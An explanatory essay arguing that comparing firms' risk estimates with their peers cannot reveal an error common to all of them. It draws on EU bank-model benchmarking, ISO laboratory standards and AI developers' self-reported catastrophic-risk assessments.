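# Why peer benchmarking cannot detect industry-wide optimism in risk judgments

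## How firms' risk judgments are compared with one another

Peer benchmarking means judging a firm's assessment of a risk by how far it is from the assessments of comparable firms. Bank supervisors apply it to the statistical models banks use to estimate how many of their borrowers will fail to repay. Researchers and outside assessors apply it, less formally, to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. In both fields, the firm assesses the risk itself before anyone compares its assessment with others. This assessment, called a risk judgment, can be a number, such as a 1% chance that a borrower defaults within a year, or a category, such as a "low" risk that an AI model helps someone to cause mass casualties.

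Peer benchmarking can identify a firm whose risk judgment differs from the rest, but it cannot show that all the firms have underestimated a risk. If regulators question only the firms that differ, benchmarking may also draw firms' judgments towards the median, which makes a shared error harder to notice.

### Why regulators let firms assess their own risks

A bank knows more about its borrowers than its supervisor does. It holds their accounts and repayment histories, and it employs the people who built its models. To check all this directly, a supervisor would have to inspect every bank on site. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* that such inspections are thorough but slow and hard to scale up. A supervisor could instead require the same amount of capital for every loan of a given type. That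 rule is simple, but it would not lower the requirement for a bank that lends to safer customers.

Capital here means a bank's own funds, which absorb losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where national supervisors agree on common rules, published *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001) to consult on a method that would tie capital more closely to risk. Under the version it issued in 2004, a bank may use its own estimates in the capital calculation if it meets certain conditions and its supervisor explicitly approves.

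A bank that estimates its own risk benefits from a low estimate, because it can then hold less capital. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) states that banks have an incentive to hold as little capital as they can, since this frees resources for profitable investment. Because banks have both the best information and a stake in the result, supervisors want some check on what they report.

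### How a lower default estimate reduces a bank's capital

An internal model is a bank's own statistical model, approved by its supervisor, for calculating the capital the bank must hold. One of its main outputs is the probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that a borrower will fail to repay within one year. Banks estimate PD for groups of similar borrowers. Some banks also estimate how much a borrower would owe at default and what share of that amount the bank would lose. Multiplying the three estimates gives the expected loss, which banks treat as a normal cost of lending and cover through their prices and provisions. Capital is meant to absorb losses in years when they far exceed the expected loss.

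A formula common to all banks works out how much capital a loan requires. The PD describes normal business conditions, so the formula first converts it into the default rate expected in a year so bad that only about one year in a thousand should be worse. It then multiplies that rate by the share of the money lost in a default, subtracts the expected loss and adjusts for the length of the loan. The result is the required capital as a share of the amount lent. Multiplying this share by 12.5 gives the loan's risk weight. A bank's exposures multiplied by their risk weights add up to its risk-weighted assets, and its required capital is a percentage of that total. The Basel II rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), set the minimum at 8%, which is why the multiplier is 12.5 (1 divided by 0.08).

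The example here is a €1 million loan to a company, due in two and a half years, on which the bank would lose 45% in a default. The risk weights below come from *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a copy of a table in the Basel II rules. The Basel Committee has since revised parts of those rules, but the mechanism is the same.

| Bank's estimate of PD | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
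|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 114.86% | €1,148,600 | €91,888 |
| 1% | 92.32% | €923,200 | €73,856 |

Halving the PD reduces the capital the bank needs for this one loan by about €18,000, or just under a fifth. The proportional effect is larger on a home loan. If the bank would lose 25% in a default, the risk weight falls from 48.85% to 31.33%, which cuts the capital by over a third. In both cases, the capital falls even though nothing about the borrower has changed. The formula applies all its caution, including the allowance for a one-in-a-thousand year, to the PD that the bank supplies, so a PD that is too low produces capital that is too low.

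### How AI developers judge their own models

A developer of advanced AI has to judge whether a new model is capable enough to contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping with a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks, and if so, whether the developer's safeguards are sufficient. Large developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out how they assess severe risks and which safeguards those risks require. They publish their conclusions in a system card, which accompanies a new model and describes how it was tested, or in a risk report, which may cover several models and be published periodically.

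The case for letting AI developers assess their own risks resembles the one in banking, except that outsiders can see even less. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before releasing them publicly. Anthropic, for example, used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, so for six weeks hardly anyone outside the company could have judged it.

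Lawmakers have largely accepted the arrangement and added reporting requirements. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which have nearly the same text, require developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for comparable documents from its signatories. Delaney and colleagues find that developers keep "significant discretion" over what goes into a report. They add that the two American laws require a company to follow its own framework but set no minimum standard for it.

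Developers have a commercial interest in mild verdicts, because a finding of danger can delay a product or restrict its sale. That interest does not always prevail. Anthropic, for example, decided against general release of Mythos Preview because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. Still, the verdict depends on how the company interprets its own tests, and developers have no common formula for their risk ratings. While a 1% probability of default means roughly the same thing at two banks, two developers who call a risk "low" may have different risks in mind, or different amounts of risk.

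### The steps of a peer comparison

Comparisons of firms' risk judgments tend to use similar methods. For example, in the exercise in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), supervisors asked large banks to rate the same borrowers.

1. The organiser sets a common question or portfolio. In the 2013 exercise it was a list of governments, banks and large companies, most of a kind that rarely defaults. Because every bank rated the same borrowers, differences in the answers came largely from the practices of banks and their supervisors, and hardly at all from differences in the loans.
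2. The firms send in their answers. Here 32 international banking groups from 13 jurisdictions reported PDs and expected loss shares.
3. The organiser finds the median, the answer with half of the firms on either side, and often the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and the highest quarter. The distance between the quartiles (the interquartile range) is a common measure of dispersion, that is, of how widely the judgments are spread.
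4. The organiser flags the outliers, the firms whose judgments lie far enough from the median to call for review. The Committee translated each bank's distance from the median into capital. Starting from a capital ratio of 10%, 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one percentage point of that figure when the Committee moved their risk weights to the median. The furthest outliers shifted by as much as two points.
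5. An inquiry follows. Supervisors visited 12 of the participating banks to test their desk analysis and to learn what lay behind the deviations. In a routine comparison the firm at this point either justifies its figure or changes it.

Many comparisons use the loans that banks actually hold instead of a common portfolio. In its report on its yearly comparison of bank models, EBA (2026), the European Banking Authority put the median bank's average PD for home loans to private borrowers at 0.76%, with quartiles of 0.48% and 1.03%. A bank at 0.4% may be optimistic or may have unusually reliable customers, and these figures alone are not enough to tell which. In the 2013 study, the Basel Committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation in credit risk weights across banks to real differences in what they held.

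A common portfolio mostly removes that ambiguity, but another remains. The 2013 exercise measured each bank against the banks' own median, so it could show whether a bank agreed with its peers but not whether the peers were right. The Committee did not try to say how much variation would be acceptable. It found that the banks ranked the borrowers in much the same order of risk but disagreed about the level of risk. A supervisor can use the agreement on order, but it does not show whether the banks' estimates are too low overall.

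The stated aims of such exercises fit this reading. In a June press release, EBA (2026) lists them as identifying undue variability, promoting best practices and ensuring a level playing field. Variability and a level playing field both concern how banks compare with one another, so an industry could score well on both with estimates that were uniformly too low.

### Other firms, later outcomes and independent standards

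An assessor can use other firms' judgments as one of three benchmarks for a risk judgment. These judgments are available immediately for any risk that several firms have assessed, and they cost little to collect.

The second method, backtesting, compares earlier estimates with later events. In banking, this usually means comparing PDs with the share of borrowers who later defaulted. Casellina and colleagues did this for banks' loans to small and medium-sized companies, using data that the EBA collected between 2017 and 2024. On average, the reported PDs were 1.5 times as high as the default rates, so the estimates tended to be too cautious. Comparing the banks only with one another could not have produced that figure, because it requires data on defaults. The ratio also varied widely between banks. A tenth of them had PDs around seven times their default rates or higher, and another tenth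 had PDs about half their default rates or lower.

One good or bad year is weak evidence about a PD, because a PD should describe the average over many years and defaults tend to cluster. In Casellina and colleagues' tests, the share of lending for which banks had set the PD too low was 16.7% assuming that borrowers default independently, but about 3% under more realistic assumptions. Outcomes are even less informative when defaults are rare. Suppose that a bank has 100 borrowers who default independently, each with a 0.1% chance of default in a year. The chance that it sees no defaults in ten years is about 37%. If the true risk were twice as high, the chance would still be about 14%, so ten years without a default do not reliably distinguish the two cases. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there is no default rate to check an estimate against.

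The third yardstick is an independent standard, meaning a requirement or measurement that does not come from the firms' own judgments. One example from bank regulation is the standardised approach in the Basel rules, published by the BIS, which sets risk weights without using the bank's own estimate of the probability of default. For an AI model, the equivalent would be a test or threshold from outside the industry. Such a standard can show that every firm falls short, which peer benchmarking cannot. It can also be crude or wrong, and standards vary in how independent they are. If rule-makers base a requirement on what firms already do, it will include some of the firms' error. The reporting template that Delaney and colleagues propose for AI developers is only partly independent. Many of its items follow what leading developers already publish, while others, especially on threats from a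 company's own staff, go beyond current practice on safety grounds. One of the template's purposes is to make comparison across companies possible.

### Honest error and deliberate understatement

Optimism here means judging a risk to be lower than it is. It can be unintentional. A bank may have fitted its model to years in which few borrowers defaulted, or an AI developer may have tested a model without eliciting its best performance. Firms may also understate a risk on purpose, to hold less capital or to meet a release date.

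The Basel Committee lists several reasons that banks' estimates differ, including the choice of reference data, the definition of default, the adjustment for the economic cycle and the treatment of borrowers who rarely default. Each choice has several defensible options. A bank that always picks the option that gives the lower probability of default will end up with an estimate that is too low, even though it has not lied and may not have noticed the pattern.

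Peer benchmarking treats honest and deliberate optimism alike, because the median and quartiles depend only on the figures that firms submit. Either kind can become a shared bias, the part of the error common to all firms. Honest errors spread when firms learn from the same data and methods. Deliberate understatement can spread without collusion, because lower estimates of the probability of default reduce every bank's capital requirement. The motive does matter for the remedy, since better data will help a bank that has made an honest mistake, but a bank that wants a low figure can keep choosing the options that produce one.

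## Why a shared error leaves the spread of estimates unchanged

When one firm underestimates a risk, its estimate moves away from those of its peers, but when all the firms underestimate it by the same factor, their estimates fall together and the relative differences between them stay the same. Peer benchmarking measures only those differences. A short model shows this, and also when a comparison can still reveal part of a shared bias.

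### The model

Suppose that several firms estimate the same risk, such as the PD of one borrower. Let θ be the true risk and xᵢ the estimate of firm i. Then

log xᵢ = log θ + b + eᵢ

Here b is the bias shared by every firm, which is negative if the firms are optimistic, and eᵢ is firm i's own error. These errors average zero across firms because any nonzero average would be part of b. The model uses logarithms to measure errors as ratios, so reporting 1% when the truth is 2% is as large an error as reporting 0.1% when the truth is 0.2%.

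Subtracting firm j's equation from firm i's gives

log xᵢ − log xⱼ = eᵢ − eⱼ

Subtracting one firm's log estimate of a risk from another's cancels both the true risk and the shared bias, b. The range, the interquartile range and the standard deviation of the log estimates depend only on such differences, so b affects none of them. The bias also shifts the median by as much as it shifts each firm's log estimate, so each firm's distance from the median stays the same. A rule that flags outliers by that distance will pick out the same firms whatever b is.

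The general level of the estimates does depend on b, but only through the sum log θ + b. A median of 2% is consistent with a true risk of 2% and no shared bias, but also with a true risk of 8% that all the firms report at about a quarter of its value. The estimates therefore do not identify θ and b separately. To separate them, a supervisor needs information from outside the comparison, such as later defaults or an independent measurement.

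A well-founded prior belief about the risk can also serve as outside information. Suppose a supervisor expected a risk of around 8% before seeing any reports, and is as unsure of that figure as of the size of the firms' shared bias. If many firms then report a median of 2%, the supervisor's best estimate becomes 4%, halfway between 2% and 8% on a logarithmic scale. The peer comparison supplies the 2%, and the prior belief accounts for the whole difference between 2% and 4%.

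If a bank's estimates for two borrowers contain the same error b, comparing the borrowers also cancels it. This is why banks' agreement on how to rank borrowers in the Basel Committee's 2013 exercise did not show whether their estimates of the level of risk were correct.

### Five firms and two possible truths

Five firms estimate the same risk at 1.5%, 1.8%, 2.0%, 2.3% and 2.6%. A reviewer flags any firm whose estimate is less than half or more than double the median, so none of the five is flagged.

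| Firm | Reported risk | Ratio to median | Ratio to truth if the true risk is 2% | Ratio to truth if the true risk is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| B | 1.8% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| C | 2.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| D | 2.3% | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.29 |
| E | 2.6% | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.33 |

The reviewer has only the reported figures and their ratios to the median, which are the same whether the true risk is 2% or 8%. If it is 2%, the firms are right on the whole, and the largest error is 30%. If it is 8%, every firm's estimate is too low, typically by a factor of about four.

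Suppose a sixth firm reports 7.5%. The median rises to 2.15%, and the reviewer flags the new firm because its figure is about 3.5 times the median. If the true risk is 2%, the flag is correct, because the firm overstates the risk almost fourfold. If the true risk is 8%, the sixth firm's estimate is only 6% too low, while the five firms that pass are all badly wrong. If the sixth firm then lowers its figure to match its peers, the reviewer loses the only estimate that was nearly right.

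A shared error can even make firms appear to agree more closely. If the true risk is 8% and each firm made only its own error, without the shared one, the first five firms would report 6.0%, 7.2%, 8.0%, 9.2% and 10.4%, a range of 4.4 percentage points. Their actual reports have a range of 1.1 points. The ratios between the firms' estimates are the same in both cases, but a reviewer who measures dispersion in percentage points would find the firms more consistent with the shared error than without it.

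AI developers often report risk in categories, which hide more than numerical estimates do. If "low" means anything below 5%, the first five firms all report "low", so their dispersion is zero and the reviewer can no longer see even the differences between their estimates.

### Precision and trueness in measurement science

Laboratories face the same problem when several of them measure something like the lead in a wine. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) deals with it by separating trueness from precision. Trueness is how close the average of a large number of results is to the true value, and precision is how close the results are to one another. Accuracy, as ISO uses the term, requires both. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) states that precision "does not relate to the true value". It also defines a laboratory's own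 component of bias relative to the overall average, not the truth, so that component is the counterpart of eᵢ. Peer benchmarking thus measures something close to precision.

Another part of the same standard, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2020), covers how to measure trueness. Its model of a single result is

y = μ + δ + B + e

where μ is an accepted reference value, δ the bias of the method that all the laboratories use, B the individual laboratory's component and e random error. Apart from the logarithms, this is the model above, with the firm's own error divided into a lasting part and a random part. The organiser estimates δ by taking the average result of all the laboratories and subtracting μ. Without a reference value there is nothing to subtract, and ISO accordingly restricts the method to cases where one exists.

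In the standard's formula for planning such an experiment, adding laboratories reduces the uncertainty of the average result but not the uncertainty of the reference value. The formula therefore implies that, even with unlimited laboratories, an organiser can reliably detect a shared bias only if it is at least 3.6 times the standard uncertainty of the reference value. If nobody has any idea of the true value, the organiser cannot detect a shared bias of any size.

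In proficiency testing, laboratories analyse samples of the same material and an organiser scores their results. Many organisers lack a good reference value, and the usual substitute is the participants' consensus, such as their median. ISO (2015), a standard on the statistics of proficiency testing, states that the consensus may contain an unknown bias if laboratories generally use a faulty method, and that the uncertainty the organiser calculates for the consensus will not reflect this bias.

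The five firms' estimates show how misleading that uncertainty can be. ISO's formula for it is 1.25 times the standard deviation of the results, divided by the square root of their number. Applying the formula to the logarithms of the five estimates, with an ordinary standard deviation instead of the robust one ISO uses, gives about 12%. The consensus of 2% would therefore appear accurate to within a few tenths of a percentage point, even if the true risk were 8%, four times as high.

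For this reason, ISO tells organisers to compare the consensus with a reliable independent value whenever they have one. The revised edition, ISO (2022), says that reference values chosen independently of the participants' results generally have advantages. It also says that its procedures can apply to expert opinions if these are in a form that can be compared objectively with a reference value or a consensus.

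The most direct printed statement of the argument is in a protocol on proficiency testing that Thompson and co-authors (2006) drew up for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. They warn that when the participants supply the consensus, an organiser may be slow to notice a bias in the whole population, because the consensus shifts with the population. If most laboratories are biased, the unbiased ones may unfairly receive extreme scores. The sixth firm is in the same position as those unbiased laboratories if the true risk is 8%.

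The protocol also criticises the common practice of judging each laboratory's distance from the consensus against the spread of results in the same round. About 95% of participants then receive an acceptable score in every round, however good or bad the group is. Thompson and co-authors write that such scores identify laboratories whose results differ from the rest, but do not show whether any laboratory is good enough. They recommend fixing the permitted deviation in advance, according to how accurate users need the results to be.

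The same authors still favour using the consensus because it costs little, participants accept it, and long experience has shown that it is usually very close to reliable reference values. They consider an undetected bias in the whole population rare, except in small populations that use the same method. This is a serious objection to treating the identification problem as a practical one, because a shared bias may be possible in theory but negligible in most fields.

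Chemists know that their consensus values are usually good because they have checked many of them against reference values. Bank supervisors can use backtesting as a similar check where defaults are common, but nobody can do this for a consensus about a catastrophe that has never happened. Chemists also consider a consensus too uncertain when it has fewer than about 15 participants, and only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models.

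Incentives also differ. A laboratory that measures lead in wine for a proficiency test has no obvious reason to want a low reading, whereas every bank that uses internal models gains from a low PD. In slides on building a consensus value from several laboratories' results, Koepke states as a principle that organisers should select and characterise the participants well enough to justify the belief that their values are roughly centred on the truth. In the model, this is the belief that b is close to zero, which comparing the participants' values cannot justify.

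The warnings from ISO and the chemists' protocol are about laboratories, so applying them to firms' risk judgments is an inference. The algebra is the same, but the size of the shared error, b, has to be determined empirically in each industry.

### Why more peers do not help

Averaging removes errors that differ from firm to firm. If the firms' own errors are independent and each has variance σ², the expected squared error of the average of n estimates, on the logarithmic scale, is

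b² + σ²/n

This is the usual division of squared error into bias and variance. Averaging more firms reduces the variance but does not change the bias. In the five-firm example with a true risk of 8%, b² is about 1.92 and σ² is about 0.05. The expected squared error is 1.97 for a single firm, 1.93 for the average of five firms, and 1.92 for the average of a million.

The same point holds if one treats the shared bias as a matter of luck, equally likely to be high or low. The firms' total errors are then correlated, because each contains the same b. Write ρ for the correlation between the errors of any two firms, which equals the share of the error variance that comes from b. Correlation makes the variance of the average of n estimates larger than it would be for independent estimates, by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The n estimates therefore carry as much information as

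n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Six firms with ρ = 0.8 count as 6/5, or 1.2. Twelve firms count as 1.22 and a hundred as just under 1.25. The formula approaches 1/ρ as firms are added, so at this correlation no number of peers is worth more than 1.25 independent ones. If the shared bias has a predictable direction, for example because all firms gain from a low estimate, even this is too generous, since averaging does nothing to a bias of that kind.

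Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They found that the upper limits on the information in such a set tend to be "remarkably low".

Measuring ρ requires questions with known answers, and tests of AI models have many. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers each classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, the formula's limit is about 2.6, however many models are added. The majority vote of the nine was right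 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

Agreement among the nine models was also weaker evidence than it appeared. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of these. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict should have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when less than one such case would be expected with independent errors. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

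*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a weaker correlation in a similar panel. Its ten AI models, which judged the quality of answers, had an average error correlation of 0.206 and counted as 3.51 independent judges. Differences in model family, instruction style or the random starting point of training did not eliminate the shared errors, so a panel can look diverse and still make many of the same mistakes. Because both studies concern AI models answering test questions, their correlations are weak evidence about the size of ρ among banks or AI developers.

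A regulator comparing banks' risk judgments would find ρ hard to measure. The banks' estimates for a hundred borrowers will rise and fall together, but mostly because some borrowers really are riskier than others. To isolate the correlation between the banks' errors, the regulator would have to subtract each borrower's true risk, which is unknown. Without it, the regulator can't detect the shared bias or tell how many independent opinions the estimates represent.

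### What a comparison can still reveal

The spread of estimates sets a lower limit on how wrong the firms are, but no upper limit. If two firms report 1.5% and 7.5% for the same risk, their estimates differ by a factor of five, so at least one must be off by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of five) or more. The first five firms' estimates differ by a factor of 1.7 at most, which shows only that at least one of them is off by a factor of about 1.3 or more.

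Comparison can also help when firms fall into groups that use different methods. Suppose half of an industry uses one data source and half uses another, and their estimates cluster around 2% and 6%. A reviewer then knows that at least one of the methods is biased. Thompson and co-authors advise organisers of laboratory comparisons who find two clusters to look for independent evidence that one is correct, for example in the details of the methods. If there is no such evidence and no other method gives a consensus, they advise against scoring individual laboratories. Using the median would hide the conflict, because the median falls within the larger group.

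A comparison reveals more if the bias varies with something that a supervisor can observe. Suppose that firms lower their estimates more when they have more to gain from doing so. If gᵢ stands for firm i's gain from a low estimate, the model becomes

log xᵢ = log θ + b₀ + c·gᵢ + eᵢ

with c negative. Subtracting one firm from another removes b₀ but leaves c(gᵢ − gⱼ), so a supervisor with enough firms can estimate c. Loans that several banks make jointly to one borrower, known as syndicated loans, allow this directly, because all the banks in the syndicate are judging the same borrower. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used such loans to estimate how far each bank's risk estimates deviated from those of the others. The deviations were related to capital in the way one would expect if banks short of capital were trying to improve their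 regulatory ratios.

*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), the published version of the study, reports that banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates than other banks in the same syndicate. The pattern remained after Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, so it does not simply reflect some banks always being more optimistic than others. It was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in loan prices, which suggests they contained less information about the borrowers. Because loan prices come from outside the comparison of estimates, they provide evidence that the estimates alone could not.

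Even a well-measured incentive effect reveals only part of the bias. Suppose reported PDs fall steadily as the gain from a low estimate increases, and a supervisor extends the line back to a bank with no gain and gets 3%. The median report is 2%, so incentives seem to have lowered it by a third. To treat 3% as the true risk, the supervisor must still assume that a bank with nothing to gain would estimate the risk correctly, meaning that b₀ is zero. If the true risk is 8%, that bank's estimate would also be too low, perhaps because it fitted its models to the same run of good years as everyone else. The median report is then too low by a factor of four, and the comparison explains a factor of only 1.5. Records of actual defaults, such as those for German loans, allow researchers to check the level of reported PDs as well as the slope.

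The method also works only if firms' incentives differ. If all firms gain equally from a low estimate, c·gᵢ is the same for each and becomes part of the shared bias. Even when incentives differ, the slope is ambiguous, because it would be the same whether banks with little capital were too optimistic or banks with plenty of capital were too cautious.

An unusually narrow spread of estimates is a warning sign, though it does not prove that the firms are wrong. Suppose five banks each estimate a probability of default from their own 5,000 borrowers, whose true risk is 2%. Each bank would expect about 100 defaults, and chance alone would typically move that number by about ten, so the estimates should vary by roughly a tenth of their value. If all five report between 1.99% and 2.01%, they very probably did not rely only on their own data. They may have pooled their records, which would make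 the shared figure more reliable than any bank could have produced alone. Or they may have bought the same flawed model or adjusted their figures to match one another.

Routine procedures can miss an unusually small spread. Under the scheme that Thompson and co-authors recommend for calculating a consensus, the organiser looks for separate populations when the spread of results exceeds the expected level by more than about 20%. The scheme has no corresponding step for a spread that is too small. To add one, a regulator would first have to work out how much firms should differ if they worked independently, and then ask those that differ less which data, models and assumptions they share.

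## Europe's yearly comparison of bank models

Article 78 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, which covers supervisory benchmarking of banks' internal models, requires supervisors to look for unusually small differences between models as well as unusually large ones. They must also look for systematic underestimation of required capital. But their duty to investigate begins only when a bank differs from its peers or when results vary widely. If all the banks agree on estimates that are too low, the article does not oblige supervisors to investigate.

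The article dates from 2013, the year of the Basel Committee's exercise in which 32 banks rated the same borrowers. According to the EBA's *Technical Advice on Benchmarking Pursuant to Article 78(9) CRD* (2015), the EBA published five reports on differences in banks' risk weights in 2013 and 2014. In late 2014 it launched two more exercises, which built on its earlier studies and the Basel work. The yearly comparisons under Article 78 followed.

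### What banks submit and what supervisors must do

At least once a year, banks that use internal models report the models' results for benchmark portfolios and explain their methods. For market risk, the risk of losing money when prices move, the EBA specifies hypothetical trading positions, and every bank with permission to model such positions calculates their risk. For loans to governments, banks and large companies, the EBA selects real borrowers that several banks have in common, and each bank reports only on those it lends to. Loans to households and small firms are harder to match because local economies and banks' business models differ, so the EBA compares averages for whole classes of loans.

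The EBA then calculates benchmark values and sends them to national supervisors, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's note on the 2025 exercise, *European Banking Authority Amends Implementing Technical Standards*. In the results published in June 2026, for example, the median bank's average PD for small and medium-sized companies was 2.24%. A quarter of the banks were below 1.59% and a tenth were below 1.01%. These figures cover banks that also estimate their own losses in a default.

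National supervisors assess the models whose values the EBA has marked as outliers. The EBA generally assesses the overall spread because, according to its 2015 advice, a supervisor with only a few banks cannot tell whether diversity is unusually high or low. The EBA is therefore mainly responsible for noticing too much agreement, but the power to make a bank change its model stays with the supervisors.

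When a bank diverges significantly from most of its peers, its supervisor must investigate why. The supervisor must order a correction if it can clearly identify that the bank's approach underestimates required capital and that differences in underlying risk do not explain the gap. The article does not require the supervisor to correct a bank whose estimates are too high.

A difference in underlying risk can be hard to rule out, even when two banks hold identical loans. The EBA's advice gives the example of a bank that calls borrowers within a week of a missed payment and another that waits 120 days. The first bank will lose less, so the two can correctly report different risks.

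Article 78 also limits how supervisors may correct a bank. Their action must not lead to "standardisation or preferred methods", create wrong incentives or "cause herd behaviour". Lawmakers thus foresaw that comparison might make banks more alike. However, the clause restricts only supervisors' decisions on corrective action, so it does not cover a bank that sees it is an outlier and changes its figure before anyone orders it to.

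The herding clause is still in force. The European Parliament's *Amendments to the Capital Requirements Directive* (2024) summarises the amending law, Directive (EU) 2024/1619. The final text, published by the Council of the EU, replaces only the opening words of the clause's paragraph and keeps the three prohibitions unchanged. It also changes "diversity" to "variability" in the passage on what supervisors should watch for, adds banks' accounting estimates of loan losses to the exercise, and allows the EBA to run the exercise every two years once it has run five times for a given approach.

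Supervisors also exchange their findings. Under an EU technical standard published on EUR-Lex, they should share how far they think a bank's models may underestimate required capital, and why.

### Why the EBA preferred peers to an external benchmark

In December 2014 the European Commission asked the EBA whether the exercise could show that internal models required less capital than the standardised approach, and the EBA had reservations. Under the standardised approach, regulators fix the risk weights without using a bank's own PDs.

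It had already dropped the idea for market risk. The standardised approach adds up charges for separate positions and allows only limited offsetting of losses on one position by gains on another. An internal model allows much more offsetting, but the benefit appears only in a large portfolio. Comparing the two methods on a small test portfolio would therefore reveal little about a whole bank.

For credit risk, most banks and several supervisors objected that the standardised approach was not sensitive enough to differences in risk. They also expected extra work and poor data, and warned that regulators might draw wrong conclusions if they treated the result as a minimum. Nobody suggested a specific external benchmark instead. The EBA kept the standardised approach as a reference, but concluded that backtesting or peer comparison was more suitable "at this stage".

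These objections apply more strongly to judging a single bank than to judging the industry. Risk weights that put safe and risky companies in one class will be wrong for many individual banks, but if they are about right on average, they can still show that the industry's estimates as a whole have become too low. The EBA partly accepted this, calling the standardised approach a useful "absolute" reference for classes of loans. It also said that minimum capital levels based on that approach, which the Basel Committee was then considering, would directly address concerns about underestimation if they worked as intended.

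The EBA advised supervisors to rely mainly on each bank's own validation of its models, especially backtesting, when deciding whether differences between banks were justified. Peer comparison would help them choose which models to examine, but they would give more weight to default records when deciding whether a model was wrong.

### What supervisors did with the latest results

The EBA's June 2026 report uses data for the end of 2024. Supervisors filled in questionnaires on 87 institutions, and in 49% of responses they answered that the benchmarks were "not used" to identify new potential underestimation. The EBA explains that in many cases existing supervisory measures, or its programme to repair banks' models, were already dealing with the underestimation.

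That is plausible, because a supervisor who has already told a bank to rebuild a model learns little from seeing the same model flagged. The figure suggests that the comparison often adds little to what supervisors already know about individual banks. It does not mean that half of the supervisors ignored the exercise, since some responses reported supplementary uses of the data.

Supervisors also judged whether banks' deviations from the benchmarks were justified. On average, they considered almost half of the estimates adequate. In several portfolios, about 10–13% of estimates were below the benchmark without justification, while the share that was above it without justification rarely exceeded 5%. Supervisors can therefore use the benchmarks to identify optimistic banks, and they identified these more often than overcautious ones. But they were assessing deviations from what other banks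 reported, which would not reveal an error that all the banks shared.

Estimates from trading models were closer together. The EBA reports that the dispersion of value-at-risk, an estimate of the trading loss a bank should rarely exceed, remained at historically low levels among 43 banks. It presents this as progress and attributes it to better data and convergence in modelling practices. Better data should make the estimates more accurate. Convergence makes them easier to compare, but also means a flaw in the common practice would affect more banks.

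### Why the outer range of estimates narrowed

The EBA also tracked the spread of corporate PDs in a fixed group of 40 banks from 2015 to 2025. The range between the 5th and 95th percentiles narrowed from 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points. (The report says this range contained 95% of the banks, but those percentiles span 90%.) The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the banks, stayed fairly stable, so the narrowing came from banks at the edges.

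A general fall in PDs cannot explain this pattern, because cutting every bank's estimates by the same factor would have shrunk both ranges by the same proportion, about 29%. The change also depends on few banks, since only about two of the 40 lie beyond each end of the outer range. The EBA left out banks whose average PD jumped abnormally from one quarter to the next, which may have excluded some that corrected their models in a single step.

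Herding is one possible explanation. A bank that expects questions about an unusual estimate has a reason to move it closer to other banks' estimates, even if it has learned nothing new about its borrowers. Herding would affect the most extreme estimates first, as happened here, but so would supervision that finds the worst models and has them corrected.

The EBA suggests that regulators and supervisors may have narrowed the spread by making banks' estimation methods more alike. It began a programme of common rules in 2016, and the European Central Bank has since carried out a large-scale review of internal models at the banks it supervises. A common definition of default has applied since January 2021, and guidelines on estimating PD have applied to most models since January 2022. Two banks that define default differently can give the same borrower different PDs and both be correct. If they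 adopt the same definition, their estimates can converge without either bank copying the other.

For home loans, a rule limited the spread of banks' loss estimates at the lower end, whatever the banks thought of one another's estimates. At the time of the exercise, a bank's average estimate of the share lost in a default could not be below 10%. The bank at the 10th percentile reported 10.07%. In their accounts, where the minimum does not apply, many banks put the share below 10%.

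Banks also estimate PDs for their accounts, and these are not subject to the same prudential minimums and safety margins as the PDs used for capital. In eight of the nine portfolios that the EBA compared, the accounting PDs varied more from bank to bank than the capital PDs. For corporate loans at banks that also estimate their own losses in default, the standard deviation was 74% of the average for accounting PDs and 40% for capital PDs. Accounting PDs vary more partly because they react more to current economic conditions. The rest of the gap is consistent with common capital rules making banks' estimates more similar, but herding could have the same effect, because supervisors had been comparing the capital PDs for years and added the accounting PDs only recently.

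Two findings count against herding as the main cause of the narrowing. The middle half of the banks did not converge, and supervisors often did not use the benchmarks to look for new underestimation, so the pressure on outliers may have been weak. A bank could still have adjusted its estimates in advance to avoid questions. On balance, common rules and supervision explain the narrowing better, because they changed what banks had to estimate and how. This explanation is provisional because many banks were still adapting their models in September 2025, and supervisors expected some to comply fully only during 2026.

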